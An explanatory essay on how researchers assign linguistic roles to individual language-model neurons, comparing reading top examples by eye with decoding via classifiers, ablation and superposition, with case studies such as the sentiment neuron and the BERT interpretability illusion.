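# Visual inspection and quantitative decoding as ways to find the linguistic role of a neuron

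## What it means to give a neuron a linguistic role

A language model is a neural network trained to predict words in large amounts of text. Nobody writes rules of grammar into it, yet it mostly makes verbs agree with their subjects and uses plurals where they belong, so it must hold some information about grammar. One line of research looks for that information in the network's smallest parts, its neurons, and tries to identify the linguistic roles of individual neurons. One neuron might respond to plural nouns, for example, and another might track a word's position in the sentence. Researchers mainly identify these roles either by looking at the text on which a neuron is active and naming the pattern they see, or by measuring how well neurons predict the labels that linguists have given to text. Both methods lead to claims like "this is a plural neuron", which can mean at least four different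 things.

### Neurons, activations and labelled text

A language model turns each word (or piece of a word) into a list of numbers and passes the list through a series of components, each of which computes a new list. Sajjad, Durrani and Dalvi (2021), in *Neuron-level Interpretation of Deep NLP Models*, define a neuron as one position in the list that any component puts out. Each layer of Google's BERT base model, for example, puts out 768 numbers and so has 768 neurons. The number at a neuron's position for a given word is its activation, so running a corpus through the model gives every neuron one activation per word.

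Labelled text, or annotated text, is text in which each word carries a linguistic category. The most familiar categories are part-of-speech tags. Here is a short sentence with its tags, and below them an invented row of activations for one neuron:

| Word | Two | dogs | chase | the | bus | past | some | children |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tag | CD | NNS | VBP | DT | NN | IN | DT | NNS |
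| Activation | 0.1 | 2.8 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 1.9 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.3 |

The tag NNS marks a plural noun, NN a singular noun, CD a number, VBP a present-tense verb, DT a determiner, and IN a preposition. Someone who looks for the highest activation finds "dogs" and may well label the neuron "plural". Averages suggest the same label, since the mean activation is 1.55 on the two plural nouns and 0.4 on the other six words. But the neuron is also active on "bus", which is singular, and hardly active on "children", which is plural. "Words ending in s" fits all eight activations. Eight words are far too few to establish the neuron's role, but the same confusion can persist in a large corpus because most English plurals end in s.

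Some numbers in a network are better candidates for a role than others. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) reserves the word "neuron" for positions that the network's design makes special, usually because the network applies a non-linear function to each number separately. Without such a function, one could mix all the numbers in the list by a reversible linear transformation and undo the mixing in the next set of weights. The model would behave identically even though every position held something different, so there is no particular reason to expect position 12, for example, to mean anything. By that standard, the 768 outputs of a BERT layer are doubtful candidates, while the numbers inside a layer's feed-forward block (the MLP, which processes each word's list by itself) are good ones.

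Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, looked for the smallest set of units that would keep Llama 3.1 8B choosing correctly between singular and plural verbs when they fixed every other unit of the same type at its average. The sets were about 100 times smaller when the units came from inside the feed-forward block than when they came from its output. With a better way of ranking the units, about 200 neurons inside the block were enough for nearly the whole effect. So a researcher may fail to find a plural neuron because they looked at the block's output instead of inside it.

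### Four claims behind "this is a plural neuron"

A researcher who says this of a neuron may mean any of the following:

- The neuron is active on some plural nouns.
- The neuron is active on all plural nouns and on nothing else.
- Someone who knows only the neuron's activation can predict, better than chance, whether a word is a plural noun.
- The model uses the neuron to handle plurals, for instance to continue with "are" and not "is".

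A few examples are enough to show that a neuron is active on some plurals. For the neuron in the table, the word "dogs" is enough. This is a weak claim, because the neuron could also be active on a large share of all other words, plural or not.

Showing that a neuron is active on all plurals and only on plurals requires two counts: how many of the words that activate it are plural, and how many of the plurals activate it. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, use a made-up image example to show why one count is not enough. In the example, there are six pictures, of a dog, a cat, another dog, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo, and a neuron is active on only the first three. Those three all show pets, but they also all show animals, so anyone who checks only the pictures that activate the neuron will score "animal" as highly as "pet" and cannot tell that "animal"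 is too broad. Anyone who checks only how many pictures of a concept activate the neuron will give "dog" and "cat" perfect scores, although both are too narrow, because the neuron is active on every dog and every cat. Only a measure that combines the two counts singles out "pet".

Reading a neuron's strongest examples only partly tests a description. If the top twenty words are all plural nouns, the description "plural noun" fits the words that activate the neuron most. The examples do not show whether other plural nouns leave the neuron inactive, and they cannot rule out that "noun" would describe it equally well.

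Saying that a neuron predicts a label is a different kind of claim, because a neuron can predict plurals perfectly without being active on any. If a neuron's activation were 2.0 on every word except plural nouns, where it dropped to zero, a classifier would quickly learn the rule, but a person reading the neuron's strongest examples would never see a plural. Prediction also comes in degrees, and it can rely on something that merely accompanies the label. The neuron in the table would predict plurals rather well in ordinary English text because of the letter s.

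None of this shows that the model uses the neuron. Belinkov and Glass (2018), in *Analysis Methods in Neural Language Processing*, describe this as the distinction between correlation and causation, and cite a case from machine translation. A classifier could predict the tense of a sentence from the translation model's internal encoding about 90% of the time, but the model's translations had the correct tense only 79% of the time. The researchers took the gap to mean that some of the information was lost between the encoding and the output. The gap is modest, and the result concerns encodings of whole sentences, not single neurons. It does not show that the model ignored tense, only that being able to predict a property from an encoding does not establish that the model uses it.

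To get evidence that a model uses a neuron, a researcher has to intervene by changing the neuron's activation and observing the effect on the output. The most common intervention is ablation, which sets the activation to zero or another fixed value. For example, *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (Shilov, Fel and colleagues, 2026) describes a group of nine neurons in the early layers of Llama 3.1 8B that responds to the plural ending -s. After the words "Finally, some NGOs", the model's most likely next word was "are". Setting the nine neurons to zero changed it to "leaders", as one would expect if the model had read "some NGO".

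That is good evidence that the group is used, but it does not show that each neuron in it is. Another of their groups contains six neurons that favour words beginning with a vowel after "an". Removing all six disrupted most predictions, while removing any single one made almost no difference. An ablation that changes nothing is therefore weak evidence that a neuron plays no part. Evidence of use also does not establish an exact match between a neuron and a role, since a neuron that contributes to verb agreement may contribute to other things too.

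### Inspecting and decoding

Visual inspection means naming a neuron's role by looking at its activations on text, with no statistical test. The researcher may print a passage with each word coloured by activation. Belinkov and Glass reproduce such a heatmap, with red for positive values and blue for negative ones. The colour changes with the word's position in the sentence, a pattern that a reader can grasp quickly. The researcher may instead collect the words or sentences in a corpus on which the neuron is most active, called its top examples, and look for what they have in common. Inspection needs no labels, so it can reveal patterns that no linguist has thought to annotate. It usually leads to the claim that a neuron is active on some words of a given kind, such as some plurals, but people tend to word this claim in a way that suggests the neuron is active on all of them.

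Quantitative decoding means measuring how well one can predict labels from activations. The researcher runs labelled text through the model, records the activations, fits a classifier on part of the text and measures its accuracy on the rest. For one neuron, the classifier may be just a threshold. For many neurons, it is usually a probe, a small classifier that gives each neuron a weight. The accuracy means little without a baseline, because if one word in ten is a plural noun, a classifier that always answers "not a plural noun" is right 90% of the time without using the activations.

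The word "decoding" comes from neuroscience. As He, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Decoding Probing*, describe the practice, neuroscientists record brain activity while people see or hear different things, and train a classifier to work out from the recording alone what the stimulus was. If it beats chance, the recording contains information about the stimulus. He and colleagues carry this over by treating the language model as the brain. They feed it pairs of sentences such as "The cats annoy Tim" and "The cats annoys Tim" and train a classifier to tell the grammatical one from the other. They do so layer by layer, which means that their results locate the information in a layer and leave open which neurons in it matter. (Engineers also use "decoding" for the step in which a model generates its output text. That sense has nothing to do with this one.)

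Decoding supports the claim about prediction. The two counts described above, taken from labelled text, can also support or refute the claim about all plurals and only plurals. Neither inspection nor decoding changes the network, so neither can establish that the network uses the neuron's activation.

Both methods also depend on the available vocabulary. Decoding can find only features that someone has annotated, and inspection is limited to patterns that a person can recognise. *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, OpenAI's 2023 attempt to have GPT-4 describe every neuron in GPT-2, raises the possibility that some neurons represent a single concept that humans have no word for. Neither method would produce the right label for such a neuron, however carefully it was applied.

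### Why concepts and neurons need not match one to one

Sajjad and colleagues use "focused neuron" for a neuron that represents one concept by itself, and "group neurons" for neurons that represent a concept only in combination. A polysemantic neuron responds to several unrelated patterns. In a well-known case from neuroscience, researchers found a cell in the human brain that at first looked like a focused neuron because it responded to pictures of the actress Jennifer Aniston. But Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues (2026) recall in *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* that the same cell also responded to Lisa Kudrow, her co-star in *Friends*.

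In general, we can expect polysemantic neurons because a model needs to represent more concepts than a layer has neurons. A layer with 768 neurons can have a separate neuron for at most 768 concepts, but a model of English needs many more to keep track of words, topics, constructions and facts. Superposition means storing more concepts than there are neurons by spreading each concept over several neurons and letting the concepts overlap.

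Ivanitskiy and colleagues illustrate the idea with three colours and two neurons. Let pure red be the pair of activations (1, 0), pure green (−1/2, √3/2) and pure blue (−1/2, −√3/2), so that the three point in directions as far apart as a plane allows. A mixture is the sum of its parts. With amounts r, g and b of the three colours, the two activations are

r − (g + b)/2 and (√3/2)(g − b).

Neither neuron now represents a single colour. The first goes up with red and down with the other two. It reads zero when there is no colour, but also when there is one part red to two parts green, and only the other neuron's value distinguishes these cases. Some mixtures are indistinguishable even with both neurons. A dark red with amounts (1/3, 0, 0) and a salmon pink with amounts (1, 2/3, 2/3) both produce (1/3, 0), so nothing later in the network could separate them. This ambiguity disappears if no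 mixture contains more than two of the three colours.

Language plausibly meets this condition. A word may be a plural, a French place name or a term from chemistry, but only a few of the thousands of possible descriptions apply to any one word. Elhage and colleagues showed that small networks can learn this arrangement in training. They gave a network five concepts of unequal importance and only two dimensions to store them in. When the concepts were usually all present, the network stored the two most important and dropped the rest. When each concept was absent 80% of the time, it stored four, and at 90% it stored all five, arranged like the corners of a pentagon. Elhage and colleagues add that it is very unclear how much of this applies to real networks.

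*Towards Uncovering How Large Language Model Works* (2024) reports a mathematical result that random initial weights can make some neurons polysemantic even when a network has more neurons than concepts. Finding a neuron that responds to several concepts therefore doesn't prove superposition.

Researchers disagree about how common such neurons are. In October 2026 Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the AI company Goodfire, argued that the mixing is largely an illusion. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* reports that his preliminary audit of the model Qwen3-32B classified about 90% of "neuron poles" (the positive or negative side of a neuron's range) as having one main job. His best-known example is a neuron in an image model that responds to both animal faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata thinks it detects pointed shapes, and Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque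 after all* adds that it also responds to pool tables but not to a dobermann's face. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind objected that Cammarata's definition of a single-meaning neuron is too loose and that several of the examples still look polysemantic.

Part of this disagreement is about how broad a description can be and still count as one concept. The same problem arises in the linguistic case, where whether a neuron is polysemantic depends partly on the labels used to describe it. Suppose a neuron responds to "dogs", "bus" and "runs". Part-of-speech tags would divide these words into plural nouns, singular nouns and verbs, but a single spelling label, words ending in "s", would cover them all.

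### Testing and grouping are separate choices

Visual inspection and quantitative decoding, which people often present as opposites, differ in two independent ways. One is whether anyone checks the interpretation of a neuron against labels, and the other is whether the method examines neurons one at a time or in groups.

| | One neuron at a time | Several neurons together |
|---|---|---|
| No check against labels | Reading a heatmap or a list of top examples | Clustering neurons that behave alike and naming the clusters by eye |
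| Check against labels | Scoring one neuron's activations against the tags | Training a probe on a whole layer |

The usual comparison is between a person reading one neuron and a probe trained on hundreds, so it changes both the method and the number of neurons at once. It is also possible to check a role without labels. Shilov and colleagues grouped neurons that repeatedly influenced the same predictions across ten million pieces of text, then tested the groups by ablation. They asked what each group was for only after this, and they used no linguistic annotation.

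Suppose a probe on all 768 outputs of a BERT layer identifies nearly every plural noun, but a person who carefully inspects the same layer finds no neuron for plurals. The person may have missed one, in which case scoring each neuron separately against the plural tags would find it. Or the information may exist only in a combination of neurons, in which case scoring them one at a time would also fail.

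## Case studies: reading single neurons by eye

A network has too many neurons, and a corpus too many words, for a person to inspect them all. Anyone who studies neurons by eye therefore has to choose which neurons to look at and which text to examine them on. Researchers have made these choices in quite different ways, and their conclusions depend on the choices as well as on the network.

### Colouring text by one cell's activation

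Karpathy, Johnson and Fei-Fei (2015), in *Visualizing and Understanding Recurrent Networks*, trained networks to predict the next character of a text. They used Tolstoy's *War and Peace* and the source code of the Linux kernel. The networks they inspected were LSTMs (long short-term memory networks), which read one character at a time and carry information forward in memory cells. These cells are the neurons in question. Each holds a number c, which the network updates at every character:

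new c = f × old c + i × g

Here g is a proposed change between −1 and 1, and f and i are "gates" between 0 and 1. If f is close to 1 and i is close to 0, the cell keeps its value. In principle, a cell could switch on at an opening quotation mark, stay on through the quotation and switch off at the end. Nobody had shown that a network trained on real text would develop such a cell.

Karpathy and colleagues looked for cells with a recognisable role by printing passages with each character coloured by tanh(c), which squeezes the cell's value c into the range from −1 (red) to +1 (blue). They found a cell that was on inside quotation marks. Another started high at the beginning of each line and fell slowly with every character until the line break, like a counter of line length. In the Linux code, some cells were on inside comments or strings, and one became more active as the code was indented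 further. The quotation cell stayed on through a quotation of about 230 characters, even though training passed error signals back over only 100. Karpathy and colleagues suggest that such cells learn from short quotations and generalise to longer ones.

A coloured passage like this shows that a network can develop a quotation cell, which was the point in dispute, but it doesn't show how common such cells are. The networks had hundreds of cells, and Karpathy and colleagues present "several examples" without saying how they chose them or how many cells they could not read. They also don't count how often the quotation cell was on outside quotations.

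There is separate evidence that the network keeps track of line length. Line breaks in *War and Peace* came about every 70 characters, and the network predicted them clearly better than a model that could see only the previous 20. But this result is about the whole network, which might have predicted line breaks just as well without that cell.

### Reading the top word sequences

Colouring shows how a neuron behaves on a passage the researcher has picked. Kádár, Chrupała and Alishahi (2016), in *Representation of linguistic form and function in recurrent neural networks*, used the activations to pick the text instead. They ran a set of image captions through a network and recorded every neuron's activation at every word. For each neuron's 20 highest activations, they read the word and the two or four words before it.

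Their network had two halves, both built from gated recurrent units, a simpler relative of the LSTM. One half predicted the next word of the caption and the other predicted features of the image. Each neuron was one position in a half's hidden state, the list of numbers it carries from word to word. In the word-predicting half, one neuron's top sequences included vehicles followed by verbs of motion ("other cars driving", "engine car traveling", "watches cars racing"). In the image-predicting half, a neuron responded to electronics ("and a laptop", "cables on it"). These descriptions hold for photo captions, but later tests on BERT showed that a neuron's top examples can suggest different roles in different corpora.

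To find neurons with a grammatical role, Kádár and colleagues first trained a classifier to predict each word's function in the sentence, such as possessive or object of a preposition. The classifier could use the activations as well as the current word and those just before it, so a neuron should have received a large weight only if it added information that the words didn't provide. They then read the sequences that most strongly activated the neurons with large weights. This is a better way to choose neurons than browsing, although they concede that some of the neurons they found still seemed to respond only to particular words.

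One neuron with a large weight for objects of prepositions had top sequences like "at a baseball" and "in a baseball". Kádár and colleagues describe all 20 top sequences as a preposition, a determiner and an object related to the outdoors. Yet one of the four they print is "a table covered", which has no preposition and nothing to do with the outdoors. The description fits most of the examples, and a reader who accepts it can easily overlook the one it doesn't fit.

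They also measured how strongly the activations went with words and with grammatical functions. For this they used mutual information, which for a neuron's activation A and a type of context C is

I(A; C) = Σ p(a, c) log [p(a, c) / (p(a) p(c))],

summed over all ranges of activation a and all contexts c. It is zero if knowing the activation tells one nothing about the context. By this measure, the gap between the two halves was larger for grammatical functions than for words, with the word-predicting half ahead. That supports the impression that its neurons are more concerned with syntax. But the comparison uses the median over all neurons in each half, so it cannot confirm the name given to any one of them.

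### The sentiment neuron

The best-known case study began with a classifier. In *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017) trained a variant of the LSTM with 4,096 memory cells to predict the next byte (roughly, the next character) in 82 million Amazon product reviews. To classify a review as positive or negative, they fitted a weight to each cell's value after the last character. They penalised the sum of the weights' absolute values, which tends to push the weights of unhelpful cells to zero. According to OpenAI's post *Unsupervised sentiment neuron*, the researchers noticed that the classifier used surprisingly few cells, then looked closer and found one that predicted sentiment well by itself.

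They inspected the cell only after that. Its final values on IMDB film reviews formed two separate humps, one for positive reviews and one for negative. They also coloured the text of six reviews by the cell's value, and the colours followed the sentiment of the text. They drew these six at random from 100 "high contrast" reviews, so the pattern presumably looks cleaner there than in an ordinary review.

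A simple threshold on the sentiment cell that Radford and colleagues found classified 92.30% of IMDB reviews correctly, and a classifier with all 4,096 cells reached 92.88%. They inferred that almost everything the model retained about sentiment was in this cell. That does not follow, because the two accuracies would be just as close if many other cells contained the same information.

Donnelly and Roegiest (2019), in *On Interpretability and Feature Representations*, checked by deleting the cell from the classifier's input and training the classifier again. Their accuracies on four sets of reviews were:

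| Cells available to the classifier | Stanford Sentiment Treebank | Rotten Tomatoes | Customer reviews | IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 91.76% | 87.52% | 91.38% | 92.28% |
| All but the sentiment neuron | 91.87% | 86.96% | 90.72% | 91.77% |
| Only the sentiment neuron | 88.52% | 84.52% | 88.33% | 91.46% |

Deleting the cell never lowered accuracy by more than 0.7 percentage points, and on the Stanford reviews accuracy rose slightly. Donnelly and Roegiest then trained 1,000 classifiers on the Stanford reviews, each using 100 randomly chosen cells. Most of these classifiers beat the sentiment neuron, so the other cells also contain plenty of information about sentiment. Still, a cell that does nearly as well as 100 random ones is unusual, even if a few other single cells came close to it. Donnelly and Roegiest also found a strongly predictive cell in their own reproduction of the model,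 with positive and negative swapped.

Radford and colleagues had stronger evidence that the model uses the cell. They fixed its value at 1 or −1 while the model generated text. At 1 the model wrote reviews like "Best hammock ever!", and at −1 it wrote complaints, though sometimes with positive sentences mixed in. Donnelly and Roegiest's deletions do not contradict this, because they removed the cell from the classifier's input, not from the language model. A cell can affect the sentiment of what a model writes even if a classifier can get the same information from other cells.

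It is less clear what the cell's value refers to. Radford and colleagues describe it as an estimate of *local* sentiment, although the name suggests the sentiment of the whole review. When Donnelly and Roegiest added the word "Wonderful" to the end of every Stanford test review, accuracy fell from 91.76% to 52.17%. On the much longer IMDB reviews, one extra word had little effect, but ten lowered accuracy to 50.30%. These classifiers used all the cells, so the test doesn't isolate the sentiment neuron, but it suggests that the final values depend heavily on the last words of a short review. When Donnelly and Roegiest averaged each cell over the whole review instead of using its final value, the extra word barely reduced accuracy.

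Other networks may have no single neuron worth looking for. In *Reverse engineering recurrent networks for sentiment classification reveals line attractor dynamics*, Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues (2019) trained recurrent networks to classify reviews directly. Individual neurons' activations over the course of a review looked inscrutable, so they treated the whole hidden state as a point in a space with one dimension per neuron and tracked that point as the network processed the review.

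In an LSTM trained on Yelp reviews, two or three directions accounted for about 90% of the variation in the state. Without input, the state settled at one of many resting points, which lay roughly along a line. Positive words moved it towards one end and negative words towards the other, while neutral words barely moved it. So its position on the line was a running total of the sentiment.

A running total is useful only if the network retains it. Near a resting point, each further word multiplies an earlier push by a factor λ, so after k words a fraction λ^k remains. A push lasts about 1/|log λ| words. In the slowest direction, this was on the order of 1,000 words (λ of about 0.999). At that rate, a push at the start of an average Yelp review of 175 words would keep 84% of its size to the end. In a direction where pushes last 100 words, only 17% would remain.

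The line can run through the space at any angle, so many neurons may each carry a small part of the total. If it ran along one neuron's dimension, an observer would find a sentiment neuron. This may have happened in Radford and colleagues' model, but Maheswaranathan and colleagues studied networks trained on a different task, so their result doesn't show whether it did.

### Following a hunch with a numerical check

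*LSTMVis* (Strobelt, Gehrmann and colleagues, 2016) presents an interactive tool for inspecting cells in groups. The user selects a phrase and sets a threshold, and the tool finds the cells whose activation stays above the threshold throughout the phrase. It then searches the corpus for other phrases on which many of the same cells are active and lists the 50 best matches. Part-of-speech tags can appear beside the activations or as colours on the matches, so the user can compare them with the activation pattern by eye.

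Strobelt and colleagues tried this on a language model trained on *Wall Street Journal* text. When they selected "a very marked improvement", the matches were all noun phrases, with different first words. When they selected a stretch beginning "has invited", they got verb phrases. This suggested that the model distinguishes the two kinds of phrase, but the researchers note that the tool cannot confirm such a hypothesis.

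So they also ran a check outside the tool. For every multi-word phrase in an annotated part of the corpus, they recorded which cells were active throughout, then used principal component analysis to plot these patterns in two dimensions. Noun phrases and verb phrases fell into largely separate regions. This is much better evidence than two searches because it covers all the annotated phrases, not just the ones someone noticed. But it is still a plot, with no accuracy score or baseline. Noun phrases and verb phrases also contain different words, so the cells might be responding to vocabulary more than to phrase structure.

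The result concerns patterns across many cells, and Strobelt and colleagues say that single cells with a clear meaning were rare in the text models they examined. The exceptions were cells for quotes, brackets and commas, similar to those Karpathy and colleagues displayed. Single cells were easier to interpret in a network trained on chord sequences from pop songs, where some switched on at the start of a familiar progression and off when it resolved.

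### Two examples from 2026

Researchers still read single neurons by eye, now mostly inside the feed-forward blocks of transformers, the type of network behind today's language models. In many recent models these neurons are gated, which makes a list of top examples harder to interpret. The activation of a gated neuron is a product of two numbers,

Swish(x_gate) × x_in, where Swish(x) = x / (1 + e^(−x)).

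Each x is a different weighted sum of the block's input. Swish(x) is close to x when x is large and positive. When x is negative, Swish(x) is slightly negative, but never below about −0.28. A positive activation can therefore come from two positive x values or two negative ones, but it usually stays small when both are negative.

*GLUScope* (Gerstner and Schütze, 2026) presents a tool that sorts a neuron's examples by the signs of its two inputs. It shows 16 examples for each of the four sign combinations, taken from about 20 million tokens (words or pieces of words). Gerstner and Schütze demonstrate it on a neuron in the last layer of OLMo-7B whose output weights promote the word "again". They saw no pattern when both inputs were positive; the two strongest examples were on "door" and the "es" of "volcanoes". When both inputs were negative, which happened on 17% of tokens, "again" was often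 the right next word or a plausible one, for example after "once".

The strongest activation in this readable group was 1.58, against 3.48 when both inputs were positive. An ordinary list of top examples would have contained only the unreadable cases, and the neuron would have looked meaningless. But the label "again neuron" would describe only part of what it does. On 68% of tokens the gate input was positive and the other input was negative, and the strongest of those examples tended to come before adverbs like "meanwhile" and "instead". Gerstner and Schütze also knew from the weights that "again" was worth looking for. Their website shows only a few selected neurons because there are too many for anyone to read.

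Balogh (2026), in *Darkness Visible*, gives linguistic names to seven neurons in the last feed-forward block of GPT-2 Small. Three of them illustrate the kind of evidence involved:

| Neuron | Name | Rate | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Clausal continuation | 88.4% | Fires on "and", "but" and "also" in mid-clause, silent at clause boundaries |
| 1245 | Argument structure | 85.5% | Fires on "leadership", "validity" and "one of the" |
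| 2600 | Concrete reference | 79.2% | Fires on "$", dates and names, rarely on "natural" or "social" |

Balogh selected neurons that fire on more than 75% of all tokens, so the 85.5% rate for neuron 1245 is almost certainly the share of tokens on which it fires, not its accuracy at identifying argument structure. Any activation above 0.1 or below −0.1 counts as firing.

This makes the examples for neuron 1245 very weak evidence. A neuron that fired on 85.5% of tokens at random would fire on any three given tokens 63% of the time. For neurons that are nearly always active, knowing where they are silent is more informative, and the entries for neurons 2 and 2600 are better in this respect. Balogh also required each neuron to fire over ten times as often on its most favoured class of tokens as on its least favoured. So the neurons distinguish between kinds of token, but Balogh does not score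 the names against annotated text or ablate the seven neurons by themselves.

The number of these neurons that fire together does seem to be related to the feed-forward block's effect on prediction. When four of the seven fired, the block raised the probability of the correct next token by 0.014 on average, and when all seven fired, the block lowered that probability by 0.020. Balogh thinks the seven jointly detect text that is already predictable. That may well be right, but it would be equally true if each neuron responded to predictability in a slightly different way and none had anything to do with argument structure in particular.

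## Experiments that test descriptions made from a neuron's strongest examples

A neuron's top examples nearly always seem to have something in common that could serve as a description of the neuron. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) tested such descriptions in two ways. They repeated the reading with top examples from a different corpus, and they mixed in lists of sentences that were not chosen by neuron activation to see whether readers found patterns in those too.

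### One neuron, three patterns

The researchers ran 624,712 sentences through BERT base, drawn from four corpora: Quora questions, Wikipedia passages from a question-answering dataset, a random sample of Wikipedia, and online novels. BERT places a special marker at the start of its input, and the final layer's output at this marker often serves as a summary of the whole sentence. The neurons here are the 768 positions in that output, so each has one activation per sentence and its top examples are whole sentences.

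Neuron 221 looked easy to name until the researchers changed the corpus:

| Corpus | Strongest sentences | Apparent pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Quora questions | Ask about the meaning of songs by Eric Clapton, Johnny Cash and Tears for Fears | Song titles |
| Wikipedia passages | Begin with "On 16 June 2006", "On 15 September 1940" and "On 20 August 2010" | Dates or historical events |
| Novels | Someone takes a document from a briefcase, a card from a pocket or a walkie-talkie from a coat | Taking out an object |

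To find out how common this was, Bolukbasi and colleagues read sets of ten sentences from a single corpus. Some sets were the top ten for a randomly chosen neuron. Others were the top ten for a random direction, which the researchers found by adding up all 768 activations with random weights and taking the sentences with the highest totals. The rest were ten random sentences. Two people read each set. They knew the corpus, but not whether the sentences were top examples or random ones.

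| What selected the ten sentences | Sets | Both readers found a pattern | Neither did | They disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A neuron | 25 | 80% | 12% | 8% |
| A random direction | 33 | 82% | 0% | 18% |
| Chance | 29 | 14% | 48% | 38% |

The readers agreed on a pattern in only 14% of the random sets, so a neuron's top sentences do tend to resemble one another. But the top sentences for random directions resembled one another just as often, so a clear pattern is no evidence that the neuron is a special unit. The pattern also depended on the corpus, and the researchers counted an average of 2.5 different patterns per neuron across the four corpora.

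The sample was small. Bolukbasi and colleagues report 25 neurons, but that is the sum of the counts for the four corpora, so it seems to be the number of sets of examples they read. The number of different neurons may well be lower.

The choice of neurons is a more important limit. By the standard of Elhage and colleagues, it is doubtful that individual outputs of a BERT layer have their own roles, so a random direction should do as well as a single position. The result might be different inside a feed-forward block, or with one activation per word. Bolukbasi and colleagues looked only informally at layers 2 and 7, where the illusion also seemed to occur.

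### Where the patterns come from

Bolukbasi and colleagues trace the illusion to the corpora, to the way BERT arranges sentences, and to the readers.

Each corpus is a narrow and peculiar sample of English. A simple classifier could identify which corpus a sentence came from with high accuracy, using its 768 activations alone. The four corpora therefore occupy different regions of the activation space. The Quora questions that activate neuron 221 most strongly are in a different region from the novel sentences that do, and there is no particular reason for the two groups to be about the same thing.

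That explains why the pattern changes. There is probably a pattern in the first place because BERT gives similar sentences similar activations. The ten northernmost houses in a country are quite likely to be in the same village, although being in the north does not make them a village. In the same way, if a question about the meaning of a song happens to have a very high activation, other questions about songs probably do too.

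To test this explanation, the researchers compared the similarities among a direction's top sentences with the similarities between each top sentence and its nearest neighbours in the full space. On a scale from 0 to 1, the two sets overlapped by 0.026 on average when readers had found a pattern and by 0.010 when they had not. A gap this large would be very unlikely by chance (p = 0.0004), but both overlaps are tiny, so it is hard to tell how much of the patterns the explanation accounts for.

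A few odd sentences also appear among the top ten for many neurons. One Quora question about a Snoop Dogg lyric was in the top ten for 56 neurons, and the most unusual 1% of Quora sentences filled 48% of all top-ten places. But these outliers don't fully explain the illusion, because it persisted when the researchers left out the most unusual 10% of sentences.

As for the readers, some were much keener than others. One found 0.56 patterns per set and another 1.6.

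Bolukbasi and colleagues did find some neurons that behaved consistently, so these results don't show that the neurons are meaningless. They sorted the sentences of each corpus into five equal groups by a neuron's activation and counted how often each of 915 common tokens occurred in each group. If activation were unrelated to token frequency, the count would rise or fall steadily across all five groups 1.7% of the time (2 of the 120 possible orders). It did so for 23% to 30% of neuron–token pairs, depending on the corpus. For 1.9% of pairs, the count changed steadily in all four corpora, which would almost never happen by chance.

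The tokens with the most such pairs were the quotation mark, "can", "is", "are" and "was". This matters for linguistic roles because someone who reads ten questions about songs is unlikely to notice that they contain slightly more auxiliary verbs than usual. Readers name the topic, which changes with the corpus, and can easily miss a grammatical tendency that stays the same across corpora. The evidence for such tendencies is only suggestive, however, because a neuron that responds to questions would also be associated with "is" and "can".

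### Neurons tied to a next word

A possible reply is that some neurons have a role that we can read from the network's weights, whatever the corpus. Neo, Cohen and Barez (2024), in *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers*, studied what they call next-token neurons, mainly in GPT-2 Large. These are neurons inside the feed-forward blocks. When such a neuron is active, it adds a fixed list of numbers, its output weights w, to the model's running representation of the text. Every token t in the vocabulary has a list of numbers e(t) too, and the closer the two lists match, the more the neuron promotes that token as the next one. Neo and colleagues gave each neuron the score

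s = max over t of w · e(t),

the best match with any token, and kept the 40 highest-scoring neurons in each of the last five layers.

Neo and colleagues argue that these neurons are more likely to behave consistently because each helps predict the same token in any context. They also took their examples from the Pile, which includes code, books and academic writing. Each of their 50 sets of top examples came from at least two of the Pile's component datasets, usually about four.

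This makes it less likely that a narrow corpus produced the patterns. But Neo and colleagues did not describe each neuron separately on each kind of text and compare the descriptions, as the original test did. They claim only that their approach "may avoid" the illusion, and accept that the illusion could still arise if a neuron's highest activations all came from one kind of text.

Neo and colleagues' own examples also show that a neuron can promote one token and still respond to quite different contexts. They looked for the attention heads (the components that carry information between words) that activate a neuron promoting the token "number". One head activated it in rankings ("peaked at number one") and another in phrases like "mobile number" and "passport number". A reader of its top examples might reasonably call the neuron polysemantic, even though "number" correctly describes the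 next word in every one. The reply therefore works better for claims about what a neuron promotes than for claims about what activates it, and it covers only neurons chosen for their close match with a single token.

### Inputs that no corpus contains

A neuron's top examples can only come from the corpus searched. If that corpus contains many reports of horse races but hardly any other races, a neuron that responds to racing in general would look like a horse-racing neuron, however many examples a person read. A bigger corpus might reveal the mistake. Another option is to construct an input that activates the neuron as strongly as possible.

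Researchers who study image models use gradient ascent to create inputs that strongly activate a neuron. They start with a random image and repeatedly make small changes that increase the activation. This is harder with text because there is no word halfway between "horse" and "car". In *Interpretable Textual Neuron Representations for NLP*, Poerner, Roth and Schütze (2018) used Gumbel softmax, which makes gradient ascent possible while pushing the input towards actual words. The resulting short word sequences activated the neurons more strongly than those found by a simple corpus search, so even the top examples in a corpus can fall short of what a neuron responds to most. But the generated sequences are often ungrammatical, and Sajjad and colleagues have warned that the neuron may then be responding to something arbitrary, such as a repeated word.

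In *Investigating the Encoding of Words in BERT's Neurons using Feature Textualization*, Baeumel, Vijayakumar and colleagues (2023) tested 924 neurons, 77 from the output of each of BERT's 12 layers, using inputs that did not have to be words. For each neuron, they used gradient ascent to find the best mixture of BERT's 30,522 vocabulary items for a single word position, then checked whether that mixture resembled a real word.

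The best mixtures produced an average activation of 42.5, against 1.3 for the single word that activated each neuron most. The mixtures also did not resemble words. Their average cosine similarity to the closest word was 0.12 (1 means the same direction, 0 means unrelated), lower than the 0.15 between "sofa" and "unit". Baeumel and colleagues point out that even the best word produces only about 3% of the activation a neuron can reach, and conclude that words are not faithful descriptions of single neurons.

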